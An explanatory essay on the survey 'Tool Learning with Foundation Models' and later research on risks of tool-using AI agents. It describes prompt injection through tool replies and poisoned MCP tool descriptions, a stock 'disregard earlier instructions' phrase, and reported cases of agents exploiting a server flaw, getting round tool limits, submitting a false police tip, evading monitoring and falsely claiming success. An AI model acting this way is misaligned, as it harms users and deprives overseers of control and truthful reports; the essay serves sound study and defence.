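# "Tool Learning with Foundation Models" (Yujia Qin and colleagues) on the risks of AI that uses tools

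## The survey, its authors and the agents it describes

*Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023), by Yujia Qin, Shengding Hu and colleagues, is a survey of research on getting large AI models to operate other software and devices. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. A chatbot's model produces only text on its own, but it can look things up and change things when connected to a search engine, a database, an online shop or a robot. Here, a tool is any outside program, service or device that a model can operate, even a pocket calculator. Qin and colleagues use "tool learning" to mean getting models to choose and operate tools to carry out a user's request. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions through tools to reach a goal.

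Most of the survey is about making such agents work. Section 5.1, which is devoted to risk, is little more than a page long and is divided under the headings adversaries, governance and trustworthiness. Risk comes up again in later passages on personal assistants, conflicting sources and physical machines.

### History and authorship

Five of the authors, including Qin, started the project in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Qin and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 17 April 2023 and revised it twice, in June 2023 and on 6 August 2024. The last revision appears minor. Its file is the same size as the June 2023 version, to the nearest kilobyte, and the text still presents ChatGPT plugins and Auto-GPT, an early program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal step by step, as the latest developments. The survey is therefore best read as a document of spring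 2023, even in copies with a later date. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in volume 57, in April 2025.

The paper lists 43 authors, two of whom are missing from arXiv's listing. Most were at Tsinghua University in Beijing; others came from Renmin University, four other universities in China and the United States, and the Chinese companies Zhihu and ModelBest. The August 2024 text, whose section numbers are used here, has a list of contributions at the end. According to that list, Ganqu Cui drafted section 5.1, on safety. Qin drafted section 5.4, on personal assistants, with Chaojun Xiao; section 5.6, on what a model should do when its sources conflict, with Yufei Huang; and section 5.7, on open problems, with Chi Han and Zheni Zeng. Qin also took part in every section and was one of three authors who proofread the whole paper.

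"Qin's view" of the risks is therefore shorthand for a group's text, and he did not write the first draft on adversaries, governance and trustworthiness. The difference in drafters sometimes shows. In section 2.4, which Qin drafted, tools make a system more resistant to attack, because a program built for one purpose is harder to throw off with a slightly altered input than a language model is, while in Cui's section 5.1 tools are new targets for attackers. Both can be true of different attacks, but a reader who took either passage alone as the authors' position would be wrong.

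Qin was a doctoral student when the survey came out. His homepage, last updated in July 2022, gave 2025 as the expected end of his doctorate at Tsinghua and named Zhiyuan Liu, later one of the survey's corresponding authors, as his adviser. Two of the papers listed there are about security. *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), which Qin wrote with Biru Zhu, Cui and others, deals with backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to make the finished model misbehave when they are activated. *Pass off Fish Eyes for Pearls* (2022), also with Zhu, deals with attacks on the methods developers use to choose among pre-trained models. Qin and Cui had therefore worked together on attacks and defences before the survey, but they had studied the model and its training rather than the tools connected to it.

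Qin later worked on building agents. *Yujia Qin*, a list of his papers in the database CSAuthors, includes *ToolLLM* (2023), on teaching models to use more than 16,000 real-world services. He then joined ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where he helped build a GUI agent, which uses a computer or phone as a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking or typing. The list also includes the paper on that agent, *UI-TARS* (January 2025).

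### How the agent works

Qin drafted the survey's framework with Weize Chen. It has four parts and a human user:

- The tool set is the collection of tools on offer.
- The environment is the world in which the tools run, real or simulated, and from which their results come back.
- The controller, usually a foundation model, plans and decides which tool to use and how.
- The perceiver turns feedback from the user and the environment into input for the controller. In its simplest form it only pastes the two together.

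Qin and colleagues mostly discuss tools in the form of APIs. To a programmer, an API is a defined way for one program to call another, but they use the word for any function that can take a model's output as its input. A weather API, for instance, takes a place and a time and returns a temperature or a wind speed.

Their worked example is a user who wants to book a flight to Beijing next week. The controller first has to infer that the goal is a reservation, with Beijing as the destination and next week as the time of travel. It then picks the airline's reservation system from the tool set and enters the destination and dates. The reservation system runs in the environment and returns a result, which the perceiver passes back to the controller. If there are no seats, the controller has to detect this and make another plan, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

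The authors write one turn of this loop as a probability, which in slightly simpler notation is:

$$P_\theta(a_t \mid q, H_t, x_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the controller's plan at step $t$, which may be a single tool call, with or without written reasoning around it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the controller's parameters, the numbers set by training. The perceiver's summary of the latest feedback, $x_t$, combines the user's feedback $f_t$ with the environment's feedback $e_t$. The history $H_t$ holds every earlier summary and plan, from step 0 to step $t-1$, and $q$ is the user's original request. The vertical bar means "given", so the probability of a plan depends on the latest feedback, the history and the user's request. In the flight example, $q$ stays the same throughout, $x_t$ includes the news that the plane is full, and $H_t$ includes the failed attempt to book it.

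Qin and colleagues then split this probability into two parts. For each tool, they multiply the chance that the controller selects it by the chance of the plan given that tool, and they sum the results over all the tools to get the probability above. An agent can therefore go wrong by choosing the wrong tool or by misusing the right one. They also note that without the feedback, the formula describes an ordinary language model, which only continues a text.

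Much of the danger also comes through that feedback. Whatever a tool returns goes into $x_t$ and stays in the history for every later step. If the perceiver only concatenates its inputs, the controller receives a remark from the user and a paragraph from a web page as one piece of text, and nothing in the formula ranks one above the other. The user gives an instruction and can give feedback, but no step waits for the user's consent. The formula is an abstraction, and anyone who builds an agent can add a ranking and a consent step.

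A controller can write out the whole plan at the start without looking at any feedback, which the authors call introspective reasoning. Such a plan fails as soon as the flights turn out to be full. The controller can instead plan a step or so at a time, using the results so far, which they call extrospective reasoning. This suits complicated tasks better, and it also lets the outside world influence the agent more often, for better or worse.

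The framework has lasted reasonably well. Yankai Lin, one of the survey's organisers, kept the same four parts when he reviewed the field in Chinese a year later in *Challenges and Advances in Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2024). He listed managing an agent's memory among the main problems, along with understanding the user, planning and using the tools. Even so, Qu, Dai and colleagues (2024) still called the literature fragmented in *Tool Learning with Large Language Models*, and offered a new survey as the remedy.

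### What counts as a tool

Qin and colleagues sort tools by how users interact with them. Physical tools, such as robots, sensors and wearable devices, act on the world or measure it. Screen-based tools are programs with buttons, menus and text boxes, like a browser, Microsoft Office or Photoshop. Program-based tools are operated by writing code, such as programming libraries, database languages and even other neural networks. The categories overlap, since a person can control a robot from a screen or through a program. The paper describes screen-based tools as having no direct impact on the physical world, but they can affect it indirectly, as when someone uses a browser to order goods.

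Qin and colleagues hold that a foundation model can in principle operate all three kinds of tool, given a suitable interface. In early 2023 the interface was often the hard part. To test whether models could make presentation slides, a job people do with mouse and keyboard, they had to write six special functions because the models could use neither. GUI agents have since removed that obstacle. This also removed a practical limit on what a model could reach, since an agent can now use a program that has no API.

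Developers can teach a model to use a tool by describing it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers, sometimes with a few worked examples. They can also train the model on records of people using the tool, or by trial and error with a reward for success. Prompting requires no additional training, and a developer can rewrite the description whenever the tool changes. However, the model's only information about the tool may then be a description that somebody else wrote.

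### The experiment with eighteen tools

The survey also contains an experiment, which Qin and Hu led. The authors connected two OpenAI models of late 2022, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, to 18 tools, including a calculator, a map service, a stock-price service, a chemical database and a simulated household in which the model had to find and move objects. They compared up to three settings: no tool, a tool with a description, and a tool with a description and examples of its use. Neither model was specially trained on the tools. Most of the tools had no existing test, so the authors wrote some requests by hand, had ChatGPT generate more and threw out the poor ones.

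With a description and examples, both models did well on much of this. They handled 99 per cent of the weather questions and about 87 per cent of the map questions. For a reader interested in risk the uneven rows are worth more:

| Tool (number of test items) | Model | No tool | Tool described | Described, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator (266) | text-davinci-003 | 85.3 | 81.6 | 92.5 |
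| | ChatGPT | 91.7 | 74.1 | 92.5 |
| Wikipedia (200) | text-davinci-003 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 35.5 |
| | ChatGPT | 34.5 | 8.5 | 19.0 |
| Search engine (30) | text-davinci-003 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| | ChatGPT | 50.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Weather (100) | text-davinci-003 | – | 39.0 | 99.0 |
| | ChatGPT | – | 92.0 | 99.0 |
| Online shopping (100) | text-davinci-003 | – | 38.4 | 37.1 |
| | ChatGPT | – | 42.0 | 35.9 |

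Giving ChatGPT a calculator lowered its score on arithmetic problems by more than 17 points when it had seen no examples of how to use one. With examples, it scored less than a point higher than it had without the calculator. "Tool Learning with Foundation Models" attributes such losses to poor use of the tool on tasks that a model could already partly solve from what it knew.

They also say that tools with examples "consistently" beat no tools, but their own Wikipedia figures contradict this. ChatGPT answered 34.5 per cent of those questions correctly from memory, 8.5 per cent with a description of the Wikipedia tool, and 19.0 per cent with a description and examples. Six of the tools have scores for the no-tool setting, which gives twelve comparisons across the two models. The tool with examples scored higher in eleven of them, so "almost always" would have been right. With only a description,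 six scores rose, five fell and one stayed the same.

Examples did not always help either. Both models did slightly worse with them in the shopping test, where a model had to find and buy a product that met a customer's specification. Qin and colleagues conclude that some tools are too hard to learn from a handful of examples and call for training instead.

These scores are out of date, since they describe two models from the first months of widespread tool use. Some of the test sets are also tiny (the search engine had 30 questions, so ChatGPT's fall there amounts to two answers), and the tests differ too much to rank the tools fairly. The scores still show that a model can have access to a tool without using it well, and that in this experiment a line or two of instruction could make the difference between scoring 39 and 99 per cent.

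"Tool Learning with Foundation Models" does not measure safety. For most of the tests the researchers wrote, human judges checked whether the model had made the right calls and reached a reasonable result. For slides, the calls only had to run without an error. Nobody tampered with a tool, and no test set consisted of requests that a model should refuse. The shopping test came from WebShop, an existing simulation that rewards a model according to how closely its purchase matches the one a person made. The score did not reflect whether the customer would have liked to be asked before the model made the purchase.

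## Tampered tools and manuals

The "Adversaries" part of section 5.1 starts with threats that chatbots already faced. Qin and colleagues cite evidence that large models such as ChatGPT handle hostile inputs relatively well, but they expect people to keep writing misleading and harmful queries. Training on huge amounts of web text also lets attackers tamper with a model before anyone uses it. An attacker can plant a backdoor, the kind of hidden trigger that Qin and Cui had studied earlier, or add corrupted examples to the training data (data poisoning).

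Qin and colleagues' more distinctive claim is that attackers can target the tools as well as the model. An attacker could mislead a sound model by altering a tool, or only its manual. Their example is a news API that attackers have tampered with so that it gives biased reports. They observe that most research on defence dealt only with the model, and argue that safety research should protect the whole system. They also want models to "scrutinize, rectify, and secure" their tools, but do not explain how.

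The warning was sound, but Kai Greshake and colleagues had given a similar one two months earlier, in a paper that the survey does not cite. They showed that text an application fetches from outside can override its instructions. Within a year of the survey, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) listed documented attacks on ChatGPT plugins that inserted phishing links, extracted users' conversations and stole code from GitHub.

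### Two ways to tamper with a weather service

When the prompt includes a manual and the perceiver simply joins the tool's replies to the user's words, the controller has no reliable way to tell whether a piece of text came from the user, the manual's writer or whoever controls the replies.

Suppose a user asks an agent whether to cover the tomatoes tonight, and an attacker controls the weather service. The attacker can make the service return a false temperature, say 12 degrees on a night of frost. The agent then gives bad advice even though it works correctly, but the damage is limited to decisions that depend on the weather. The attacker can also make the service return an instruction, such as to forward the user's email to a stranger. If the agent follows it, the damage depends on what other tools the agent has. In the survey's formula, the false temperature corrupts the feedback $x_t$,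 while the instruction competes with the user's request $q$.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. Tool poisoning means changing a tool or its description to mislead or hijack a model that uses it. The two overlap when an attacker puts the instructions in the tool's manual, where they can affect the agent before it calls any tool.

Qin and colleagues worry about "erroneous outcomes", so they describe the false temperature. Later research is mostly about the instruction, perhaps partly because hijacking is easier to measure. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, for example, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) chose data theft as their main target because it leaves a clear signal that an observer can check independently.

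The weather example also shows a limit of section 2.4's claim that tools improve robustness. A tool's resistance to altered inputs protects only the computation inside the tool. The model still writes the tool's input and reads its output, and every added tool brings in more text from outside. "Tool Learning with Foundation Models" nevertheless repeats the claim in section 5.1, shortly after warning that attackers may target tools.

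### Checking one source against another

Section 5.6 of "Tool Learning with Foundation Models" proposes that a model dealing with unreliable sources should first detect that they disagree, then verify which of them to trust, and explain its choice. In one of the paper's trials, ChatGPT first answered that Real Madrid had won the Champions League 13 times, then changed its answer to 14 when shown a Wikipedia passage about the club's 14th title. In another trial, ChatGPT was given the Wikipedia passage together with a Bing result that put the total at 13. It reported both figures and suggested that the sources might be counting different things.

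Each example is a single conversation. In the one with two sources, ChatGPT detected the conflict but did not resolve it. In the other, it used the tool's figure instead of its own, and its answer was right only because the passage was right. If an attacker had changed the passage to say 15 and ChatGPT had accepted it as readily, the answer would have been wrong. ChatGPT also claimed that its answer had changed because it had "since been updated", when it had only read the passage.

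An agent can catch a false temperature by checking a second weather service, as long as the attacker does not control both. Cross-checking is weaker against the survey's example of a biased news API, because a service can slant the news by leaving stories out. The reports it does return may all agree with other sources.

This kind of check does not work against injected instructions. An instruction to forward someone's email is neither true nor false, so a second weather report cannot contradict it. The instruction does conflict with what the user wants, but section 5.6 deals only with conflicts over facts, not over who may give orders.

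### Instructions in a tool's reply

Zhan and colleagues built an early benchmark for injection through tool replies. They combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. An agent that used GPT-4 with ordinary prompting followed the attacker's instructions in 24 per cent of valid runs. This rose to 47 per cent when the researchers added a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to call tools followed the attacker's instructions in about 7 per cent of valid runs, with or without the phrase. The tools were simulated, and the tampered field held only the attacker's instruction, without the ordinary text that might surround it in a real review.

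Attacks succeeded more often when the tampered field could hold free text, such as the body of a tweet, than when it held something narrower, such as the name of a calendar event. This suggests that the developer in the weather example could partly defend against attacks by accepting only numbers from the service. An attacker could still falsify the temperature but could not insert an instruction.

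Attackers can also try many times. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no trace in its final answer to the user. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times and worked on every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

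These rates are less reassuring than they look because an attacker can keep trying. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant pace for every model, and if each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of success. However, contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually cannot.

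GUI agents, the kind that Qin went on to build, face the same problem on the screen. In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues tested ten models as computer-operating agents. On tasks with misleading text in the environment, the agents completed the risky action 88.9 per cent of the time on average. That figure probably overstates the danger, because the researchers favoured tasks that often triggered the risk in trial runs.

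### Instructions in a tool's manual

A developer can restrict a weather tool's reply to numbers, but the tool's manual has to explain it in words. Qin and colleagues wanted a unified interface through which models could use many different tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, has become the common standard of this kind. Anyone can offer tools by running an MCP server. When an agent connects, the server sends the names and descriptions of its tools, and the agent's software adds them to the model's input. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the protocol doesn't limit the length or content of a description.

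Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this danger in *MCPTox*, using 353 tools from 45 real servers and 1,348 test cases. In each case they added a tool with a malicious description, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. The added tool never had to run, because its description contained instructions to misuse a different, legitimate tool. For example, the description of a clock tool could affect how an agent handled private files. The attacks succeeded in 36.5 per cent of cases on average across 20 model settings, and in 72.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1-mini.

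The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time, left the choice of tool unchanged but altered a detail, such as the recipient of an email the user wanted to send. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches models to detect harmful content, which a normal-looking call to a trusted tool does not contain.

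They also found that more capable models were often easier to hijack because they followed instructions better. Newer results do not support this as a general rule. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 22.9 per cent of the time overall, ranging from 0.4 per cent against Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent against Amazon's Nova Pro.

Their experiment is also more realistic, because the agents ran the tools and a decoy server recorded any secrets that reached it. In 64.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the strongest evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's tool call. The decoy server received a secret in 12.1 per cent of the successful attacks, or just under 3 per cent of all runs. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the attacker's text as a prompt injection and then followed its instructions anyway.

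Whether malicious text is more dangerous in a tool's replies or in its description depends on the model. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models by putting the same malicious text in one place or the other. It used *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. On average, attacks succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time through replies and 31.5 per cent through descriptions, but the results varied widely between models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time through replies and 74.6 per cent through descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 never followed the instruction in a reply but followed it 29.4 per cent of the time in a description, so a developer who tested only replies would have missed the weakness.

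This result is in tension with an earlier one. When Wang and colleagues moved instructions from *InjecAgent* into tool descriptions, almost none of them worked, and they concluded that a poisoned description needs to specify when the model should act. But they tested only one small model, Qwen3-8b. Given the figures from Sakib and colleagues, it is unsafe to assume that text designed for replies is harmless in a manual.

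### What defences achieve

Sakib and colleagues also tried three defences on three models, using banking tasks. One repeated the user's request, another put markers around outside text, and the third withheld tool specifications from the model. The figures are percentages:

| Defence | Successful attacks through replies | Successful attacks through descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
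| None | 18.1 | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| Marking outside text | 17.4 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
| Withholding tool specifications | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

Marking outside text made almost no difference here, although it seems the obvious fix for a perceiver that mixes all its inputs together. Marking helps only if the model reliably gives the marked text less authority. Withholding tools stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks.

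Even an attack success rate of zero applies only to the attacks tested. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for evidence that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past methods that had reported no successful attacks.

Another approach is to inspect descriptions before the model receives them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searched for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, but also 7.2 per cent of 125 harmless descriptions. Human reviewers can miss attacks too. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) deals with hidden characters, which can make the text a person approves differ from the text the model receives. A server may also change a description after the user approves it.

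A stricter rule would take tools away from an agent as soon as it reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) applies such a rule to an assistant that sends an email. The agent reads the tool descriptions first, and these count as untrusted, so the rule takes effect at the start of the session. It leaves only the tool for writing to the intended recipient, which would block an attempt to redirect the message. The rule suits a task whose tools the developer can list in advance, but it would leave few tools for an agent that has to discover what it needs along the way.

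Most of the protection in use comes from the models themselves. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests across 12 frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, counting OpenAI's plain API as one. Attack rates were between 23 and 26 per cent in nine of them, and an inspection of the code found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any of the 12. Two frameworks had lower rates by accident, Pydantic AI (16.6 per cent) because it rejects tools with duplicate names and AG2 (4.6 per cent) because it restricts how tools run.

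The neglect of everything around the model, which Qin and colleagues criticised in 2023, thus continued after a standard for connecting tools was introduced. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the problem to four vendors, who rejected all of them.

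## Powerful tools, misuse and broken rules

Even if nobody has tampered with its tools, an agent can do harm because its user asks it to, or because it does a harmless task in a harmful way. In the two paragraphs on governance in section 5.1, Qin and colleagues ask which tools a model should have and whether it will follow the rules while using them.

### Which tools a model should have

Qin and colleagues consider calculators and translators safe, but warn that giving a model internet access or letting it make real-world decisions "could be perilous", because it might spread falsehoods or endanger lives. They want researchers and companies to think carefully before letting a model master a tool. Their own experiment gave two models a search engine, a mild form of internet access but still among the uses they warn about.

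Safe tools are hard to separate from dangerous ones because the danger depends on what passes through a tool and what other tools are available. A translation service is harmless for a menu but less so for a confidential contract, since whoever runs the service receives the text. Reading a user's private email and sending web requests are ordinary functions, but an agent that can do both can leak the email, by mistake or through prompt injection. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeToolBench*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to download a medical report and send it to a group of colleagues. Downloading a file and sending a message are each routine, but sending that file to those people is harmful.

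Reviewing tools one at a time will miss such cases, and reviewing every combination becomes impossible as the number of tools grows. The survey's 18 tools form 153 pairs, while the 16,000 services in Qin's later *ToolLLM* project form about 128 million, not counting sequences of three or more.

Models can also make tools. In section 5.3, Qin and colleagues mention a to-do-list plugin that GPT-4 wrote for ChatGPT. They also show ChatGPT using a weather forecast function to build a new one, meant to average the temperature over the next few days. The new function has a small error that they do not mention. It starts counting at day zero, so a request for the next three days returns the average for today and the following two. If models can make new tools, a list of approved tools is never complete. It would include the forecast function but not the one ChatGPT built from it.

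Another approach is to sort actions instead of tools. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tells organisations to consider whether an agent can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo the change. In one of its case studies, the company Dayos uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests by itself, including password resets and others that are easily reversed. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent may not handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

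### A program that checks each call

Section 5.2 of the survey is about large systems such as databases, which can have more than 500 settings. Qin and colleagues accept that models will sometimes produce wrong or unintended actions there, and suggest adding a "checking layer", a separate program that tests each call before it runs. They name one option, an SMT solver, which works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once.

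They give no example, but a shop's refund tool shows how it would work. Suppose a customer paid $p$, the shop has already refunded $s$, and the agent proposes to refund $r$. The rule is:

$$0 < r \le p - s$$

If the customer paid 100 and has had nothing back, a refund of 120 breaks the rule and the checker blocks it. The rule needs $s$, the amount already refunded, because two refunds of 60 would each pass if compared only with the price of 100. After the first, only 40 is left to refund, so the checker blocks the second. The checker should also take $p$ and $s$ from the shop's own records, since a mistaken or hijacked model could supply figures that let a bad refund through.

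Suppose the customer only wanted to exchange a coat for a larger size, and the agent refunds the full 100. The call satisfies the rule, so it goes through. The rule does not cover what the customer wanted, and a solver cannot infer that from the conversation. Qin and colleagues expect the layer to produce "both legal and reasonable" interactions with tools, but a solver can guarantee only that a call is legal under the rules somebody has written down.

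A fixed rule does have the advantage that no wording can override it. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA similarly recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

A checker placed at the refund tool also catches refunds that a model makes through a function it created, whatever the function is called. GUI agents are harder to check this way because they act by clicking a position on the screen. A checker can't apply a refund rule to a click until something identifies the button, though the shop's own server could apply the rule instead.

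Some newer checkers use a trained classifier instead of fixed rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can recognise behaviour that is hard to define in a rule, but it can misjudge a case that a rule would get right.

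### Users who intend harm

Qin and colleagues write little about misuse by an agent's own user. They mention a long-standing worry about misuse but do not discuss when an agent should refuse a request.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSword*, ran one of the early tests. They gave 11 models 440 test cases in six scenarios:

- plain harmful requests
- harmful requests with a jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's refusals
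- tools with swapped names
- tools whose descriptions warned of danger
- harmful text in a tool's reply
- false or conflicting replies

Two of the scenarios bear directly on governance. The figures are percentages of 55 cases each:

| | Harmful requests not refused | Dangerous tool chosen despite the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81.8 | 92.7 |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 21.8 | 54.5 |
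| Qwen-chat-72B | 5.5 | 87.3 |
| ToolLLaMA-2 (both versions) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| People | 3.6 | 0.0 |

Neither version of ToolLLaMA, which came out of Qin's *ToolLLM* project, refused any harmful requests. The larger of the two Qwen models was better than the smaller at refusing such requests but worse at avoiding bad tools, which suggests that these are separate skills.

Access to tools also made models less likely to refuse requests. With one of the jailbreaks, GPT-3.5-turbo failed to refuse 12.7 per cent of requests in ordinary conversation and all of them when it had tools. These models are long out of date and the samples are small, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that a model that refuses a request in a chat may not refuse it as an agent.

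*SafeToolBench* is larger, with 1,200 risky instructions in 16 everyday areas such as banking and healthcare. Half involve one app and the rest involve several. GPT-4o wrote the instructions, and Xia and colleagues kept only those that three graduate students all judged valid and risky. The models had to spot the risk from the instruction and the planned tool calls, before any of the calls ran.

When prompted only to complete the task, the models flagged none of the 1,200 instructions. GPT-4o flagged about 71 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B about 27 per cent when asked whether the instruction was risky. Much of the failure therefore came from the models not raising risks unless asked.

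Xia and colleagues got better results by having the model score each plan, in slightly simplified notation, as follows:

$$S = U + \max_{a \in p}(T_a + C_a)$$

Here $p$ is the plan and $a$ is one of its tool calls. $U$ is the risk in the user's instruction, including how sensitive the data are. $T_a$ is the general risk of the tool, which depends, for instance, on whether its effects are irreversible. $C_a$ is the risk of this particular call, with the values it is given. A plan that scores above 10 needs further approval. With this method, GPT-4o caught 83.0 per cent of the risky instructions involving several apps and 80.7 per cent of those involving one.

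The formula counts only the riskiest call in a plan. Two calls that score 4 and 5 contribute 5, even if together they do far more damage than either would alone. Only $U$ covers the request as a whole, so it has to account for most of the harm from combinations. Xia and colleagues traced 47 per cent of GPT-4o's remaining errors to judging the instruction and the tool together, more than to any other cause. GPT-4o also missed a request to set an air conditioner to 0 degrees overnight, which they attributed to poor common sense.

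The benchmark's score is a limited measure of misuse. Every instruction in the benchmark is risky, so a model that objected to everything would score 100 per cent. Many of the users also seem careless rather than malicious, like the one with the medical report.

False alarms are a problem in this kind of testing. *ToolEmu* (2024), an earlier benchmark, used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools so that agents could fail without hurting anyone. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers judged that only 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified were real-world risks.

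The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests where they operated a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes.

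In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) also describes cases outside the laboratory, in which people abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm they did. It considers AI's help at every stage of a cyberattack more dangerous than its ability to write attack code in bulk.

### Models that break the rules

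Qin and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, on whether models keep to the rules. Training a model on results does not control how it gets them. For example, if developers reward a customer-service agent for every complaint it closes, it may learn to refund everyone. Qin and colleagues thought earlier systems had avoided catastrophe only because they were too limited, and that foundation models would have to follow rules as well as finish tasks.

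Amodei went on to co-found Anthropic, whose models later provided an example. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting round limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

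Anthropic classed most of this as "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is close to what the 2016 paper warned about, since Claude was still pursuing the goal it had been given, but by the wrong means. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that instead pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions.

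The same pattern appeared in more serious cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic had reported earlier in 2026. The company found that the models involved kept to their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop the task. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

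The best-known case in the October report involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

Claude's false homicide tip did not clearly break a rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The tip resembles the unwanted refund, which no rule forbids but any sensible employee would know not to make. Another case looks more like disobedience. Fortune reports that a model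 submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nearly twelve weeks after Claude had sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Press accounts put that delay at two months.

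Anthropic said that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact, and that it had notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic removed this tool because it could not yet rely on the models to use it properly, which again raises the question of which tools a model should have.

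Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for such behaviour in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which gives a better idea of how common it is than a handful of incidents can. About 2 per cent of sessions contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent a severe case of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code into the main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Each behaviour occurred in roughly 170 sessions, which is a lot for software that people leave to work unattended.

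Tests may exaggerate the problem for some models. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six of their models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but its results improved substantially when it was told the test's true purpose and worsened substantially when it was told a false one. A model may therefore score poorly partly because it guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

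### Who answers for the harm

Qin and colleagues ask researchers and companies to deliberate before giving a model a tool, but do not say who is responsible if the decision turns out badly. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in the Philadelphia case, because Anthropic made the model, set the task and ran the agent. It is harder to assign for the refund agent, which a shop might buy from a software vendor that built it on another company's model. After a wrong refund, the shop could blame the vendor for a missing rule, the vendor could blame the model, and the model's developer could say the shop gave the agent too much access.

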